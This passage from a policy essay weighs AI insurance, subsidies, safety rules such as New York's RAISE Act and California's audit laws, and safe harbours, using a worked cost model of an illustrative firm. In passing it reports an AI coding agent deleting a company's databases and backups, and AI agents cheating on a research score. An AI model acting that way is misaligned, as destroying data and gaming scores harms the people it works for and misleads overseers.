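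Trout finds all of these problems in frontier AI, but does not expect ordinary insurance to solve them. He proposes making the few leading developers insure against the catastrophes that normal policies exclude, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a reason to check on the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer it owns itself, because the risk would stay with the same owners.

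This seems a sensible way to use insurance, though a mutual with only a few members can't spread a $41 billion loss very widely. Its premiums would also depend on the same guesses about rare events as the firm's own budget does. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that could benefit from such a law, though it did not fund the paper.

### The insurance firms can buy

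Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. General liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and some claims such as defamation, often didn't mention AI, so companies could hope they were covered for it. In January 2026 the body that drafts standard wording for US insurers introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and advertising claims, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to other policies, including those that protect directors and officers.

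AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have each asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI claims. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley's exclusion would apply even to products that merely contain AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. A fault in a model that thousands of companies use would be far harder to cover, because insurance depends on most customers not making claims in the same year.

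Cyber insurers have taken the opposite approach, and the leading ones now state that they cover AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, or nothing if there was no intruder. There was no intruder in April 2026 when an AI coding agent at PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the company's databases and backups in nine seconds.

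A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. Such a policy would hardly change the illustrative firm's safety budget. If the firm spent nothing on safety, the policy would pay at most $5 million a year on average, and even with a fixed premium it would lower the best budget by less than $1 million. The policy may be more useful as an audit, because insurers often test a model in simulations before they agree to cover it.

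The largest AI companies would like billions of dollars of insurance cover. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, says such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses instead. If the government covered everything above $11 billion for free, the illustrative firm could lose at most $11 billion, just as if it went bankrupt at that point, and its best safety budget would again be $50 million. A government that offers this protection should charge for it, and charge safer firms less.

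### Subsidies

If the government pays half of the illustrative firm's safety costs, each dollar of safety costs the firm 50 cents. It should keep spending until the last dollar avoids only 50 cents of its own losses:

z* = (√20 − 1) / 0.02 = about $174 million

The chance of an incident falls to 2.2%. The government pays $87 million a year, but total safety spending rises by only $66 million, because $21 million of the public money replaces what the firm was already spending. The subsidy is still a good investment in this example because it prevents about $460 million a year in losses to society.

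The government could get the same result for $33 million by paying half of the firm's spending above $108 million. To do this, it has to know what the firm would have spent anyway. It could use past spending instead, but then a firm that expects the scheme has a reason to delay safety work until the scheme begins.

The US research tax credit uses past spending in this way. Under its simplified version, a company can claim 14% of the amount by which its qualifying research costs exceed half their average over the previous three years. For a company with steady costs, this is worth 7% of its research spending. If all the illustrative firm's safety work qualified, its best budget would rise from $108 million to about $114 million. In practice, much of it would not qualify, because the credit excludes routine testing. Research that makes models more capable does qualify, so the credit does not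 make safety research cheaper relative to capability research.

A credit for safety research alone would fix this, but someone would have to decide what counts, since much safety work also improves the product. If the illustrative firm relabelled $100 million of product work as safety research, a 50% subsidy would cost the government another $50 million a year without funding any more safety research. The tax office could limit the credit to costs that are easier to check, such as payments to independent evaluators. It could also require firms to publish the results. In the earlier example, a research programme that costs $100 million a year was worth about $67 million to one firm and over $330 million to five firms combined. A credit of slightly over a third would be enough for one firm to pay for the programme and share the results.

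A government that offers a prize doesn't have to pay for failed research. Suppose a team needs $20 million to look for a method and has a 25% chance of finding one. If the method is worth nothing to the team, the prize must be at least $80 million to make the attempt worthwhile. Small laboratories may not have $20 million to risk. The organisers also need a test of whether the method works. AI agents cheated in Anthropic's alignment research, which showed how easily a score can reward the wrong thing.

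Grants suit research that has no such test. New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University started with $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state university system, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. The centre will test advanced AI systems, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre is unlikely to replace firms' own tests of unreleased models, so the public money should mostly fund work that the firms would not have done themselves.

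### Rules

A regulator could cap the illustrative firm's chance of an incident at 2% a year. The firm would have to spend $200 million, and its net benefit would fall by $34 million. The extra $92 million of safety spending would lower the expected loss to everyone by about $580 million a year.

A rule costs each firm less when its rivals also have to obey it. In the earlier race between two firms, each spent $62 million on safety and earned $215 million. If a rule made both spend $200 million, neither would fall behind the other, and each would earn $200 million. The rule would cost each firm $15 million, compared with $34 million if only that firm had to obey it.

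The difficulty is checking the 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher, a regulator would need about 150 firm-years without an incident. None of these laws sets such a limit. They mostly require documents, reports and audits instead:

| Law | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting incidents | Fines possible since August 2026 |
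| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for AI auditors | Signed in September 2026; not yet fully in operation |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, plus independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

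The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the rules in the three states. A safety framework is a developer's own plan for assessing and controlling serious risks. The Illinois law has the strongest outside checks of the three because it requires audits.

The size of the fine matters as much as the duty. The illustrative firm gains $34 million a year by ignoring a 2% limit, so the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to be more than that. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. A fine of that size would deter the illustrative firm if the chance of being caught were above 3.4%.

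New York's penalties are far smaller. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even a firm certain to be caught would lose little. The law also gives victims no new right to sue. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less in that framework.

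Still, New York's law may have more effect than its fines alone would. Companies will have to tell the state about serious incidents they might have kept quiet, and customers and insurers can use the published reports. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and its attorney general announced a special AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Large developers must also pay the scheme's running costs, and a company can be charged $1,000 for each day its disclosure is late, according to the New York State Senate.

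California's new laws regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register first. Auditors can't check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would bias them, and they must keep their records for ten years. Those with proven expertise can apply for a higher status, but the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria. These rules make a lenient auditor less likely, but a developer can still choose and pay its own auditor, or decide not to have an audit.

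In a later executive order, dated 18 September, the governor brought some of the deadlines forward and told officials to report by 16 November on placing independent verifiers inside AI laboratories and on a government-checked "kill switch" for frontier models.

Congress could still replace parts of the state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), attempts to override them had come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but one of its two sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. A firm deciding whether to build a costly compliance system should therefore expect the duties to last, though their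 details may change.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability if it meets a standard in advance. The firm knows what it has to do, whereas under an ordinary negligence rule it may find out only in court. But the firm may do no more than the standard requires.

The safe harbour in California's SB 813 weakened as the bill was amended. In March 2025 the bill gave a developer civil immunity for harm from an AI model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May it only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit. According to Mondaq,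 the exact meaning is unclear, but a court might count an audit in the company's favour.

The next table shows how the first two versions would affect the illustrative firm if it were otherwise liable for half of all harm. To be certified, the firm must spend a given amount on safety. With a presumption, victims are assumed to win a quarter of what they would win without one.

| Protection | Spending required | Firm's best budget | Chance of an incident |
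|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $304M | 1.4% |
| Immunity | $150M | $150M | 2.5% |
| Presumption of care | $150M | $174M | 2.2% |
| Immunity | $450M | $450M | 1.0% |

Immunity with a low standard halves the firm's safety budget. With a presumption, the firm can still be held liable, so it spends more than the certificate requires. Immunity works well only if the standard is set correctly, and a standard written in 2026 may be much too low for the models of 2028. The final version of SB 813 is less likely to weaken safety incentives than the first, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

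### Government purchasing

A government can also reward safety through the AI it buys. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance trade group, wants government to buy AI only from firms that follow recognised security practices. He also proposes safe harbours, grants and a public backstop for insurers, and argues that an incentive has to be large enough to change behaviour.

Government purchasing rules can change a firm's revenue. Suppose a government will buy only from firms with less than a 2% chance of an incident. The illustrative firm gives up $34 million a year if it meets that standard, so it will meet it if government contracts bring in more than that in annual profit. The policy needs no new fines, but it has no effect on a firm that doesn't want the contracts. A government can also use its purchasing power to weaken safety limits, as the Pentagon did when it demanded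 that Anthropic drop two of its restrictions on the use of Claude.

### Comparing the instruments

The table below shows the illustrative firm's best budget when it can pay whatever it owes and when it can pay at most $11 billion.

| Instrument | Budget if it can pay | Budget with the $11B limit | Main public cost | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $108M | $50M | None | Nothing |
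| Liability for half of all harm | $304M | $117M | Courts | The harm and who caused it |
| Compulsory insurance for the firm's own losses, priced by risk | $108M | $108M | Little, without a public backstop | How safeguards change the risk |
| Subsidy for half of safety costs | $174M | $91M | $87M a year, or $46M with the limit | Which spending is for safety |
| 2% limit on yearly risk | $200M | $200M | Regulator's staff | How high the risk is |

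Liability raises the safety budget most when the firm can pay damages, and of these policies it requires the least information in advance. It loses most of its effect when the largest losses exceed what the firm owns. A subsidy still helps a firm with few assets because the money arrives before any accident, but the government has to pay it every year.

The 2% limit works best against a catastrophe, if the regulator can enforce it. With the $11 billion limit, obeying the rule costs the firm $90 million a year instead of $34 million, because bankruptcy would have spared it much of the loss that the extra spending prevents. For the same reason, the expected fine has to be higher for firms that are less able to pay.

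Liability is probably the best main tool for ordinary harm, such as bad advice or leaked data, which courts can measure. For catastrophes, governments need a tool that works before the harm happens. Rules about testing and security are the most practical choice today, because insurers don't sell enough cover. Governments must also consider which firms in the supply chain to regulate, since a weak standard for deployers can lead a provider to do less safety work.

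### Objections

The most common objection is that rules slow innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also doesn't settle whether the laws are worthwhile, because it counts the benefits to the government of faster growth but not the cost of accidents.

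The objection is stronger when a rule delays products. The 2% limit costs $92 million a year in extra safety work and prevents about $580 million of losses. If it also delayed one launch a year by three weeks, at the $200 million a week assumed earlier, the firm would lose another $600 million. Part of that would go to rivals who served the same customers, so the loss to society would be smaller. But a regulator that counted only the cost of the safety work would leave out the delay, which is the largest item.

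Companies also complain about following different rules in each state. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed California's audit laws because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A developer that has an incident may have to report it within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. This difference adds little cost, because a company can send both reports within 72 hours. Duplicate audits would cost more, so California's officials must let companies reuse similar audits where possible.

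Matt Schruers, the president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in December 2026 that conflicting rules would burden small businesses most and might drive some services out of a state. At the same event, the privacy advocate Alan Butler replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections in a national law, which would give companies one standard without weakening those protections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both arguments. They are compatible if the national standard is strict enough that states see little need to add to it.

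Others suspect that large companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, the government should ask who would benefit from those rules. Harrison (2025) agrees in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* and sees much of the talk about AI safety as an attempt to protect the market leaders. He is a partner at Contrary, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so he has an interest in the question too.

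Many compliance costs are fixed, so it is reasonable to suspect that large companies support safety rules because the rules burden smaller rivals more. A $2 million audit takes 0.2% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $1 billion, but 10% if it is $20 million. OpenAI supported both of California's audit laws and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. This could mean that OpenAI wants a safer industry, or that it expects to meet the rules more easily than its rivals.

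New York's law reduces this problem by placing most duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller companies have to report incidents and publish basic information only if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which few of them could afford. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model isn't covered as a developer. The exemption protects competition, but it also applies to start-ups with too few assets for the threat of liability to make them careful. Their customers could still require them to carry insurance, and the provider of the underlying model could require basic safeguards in its contract.
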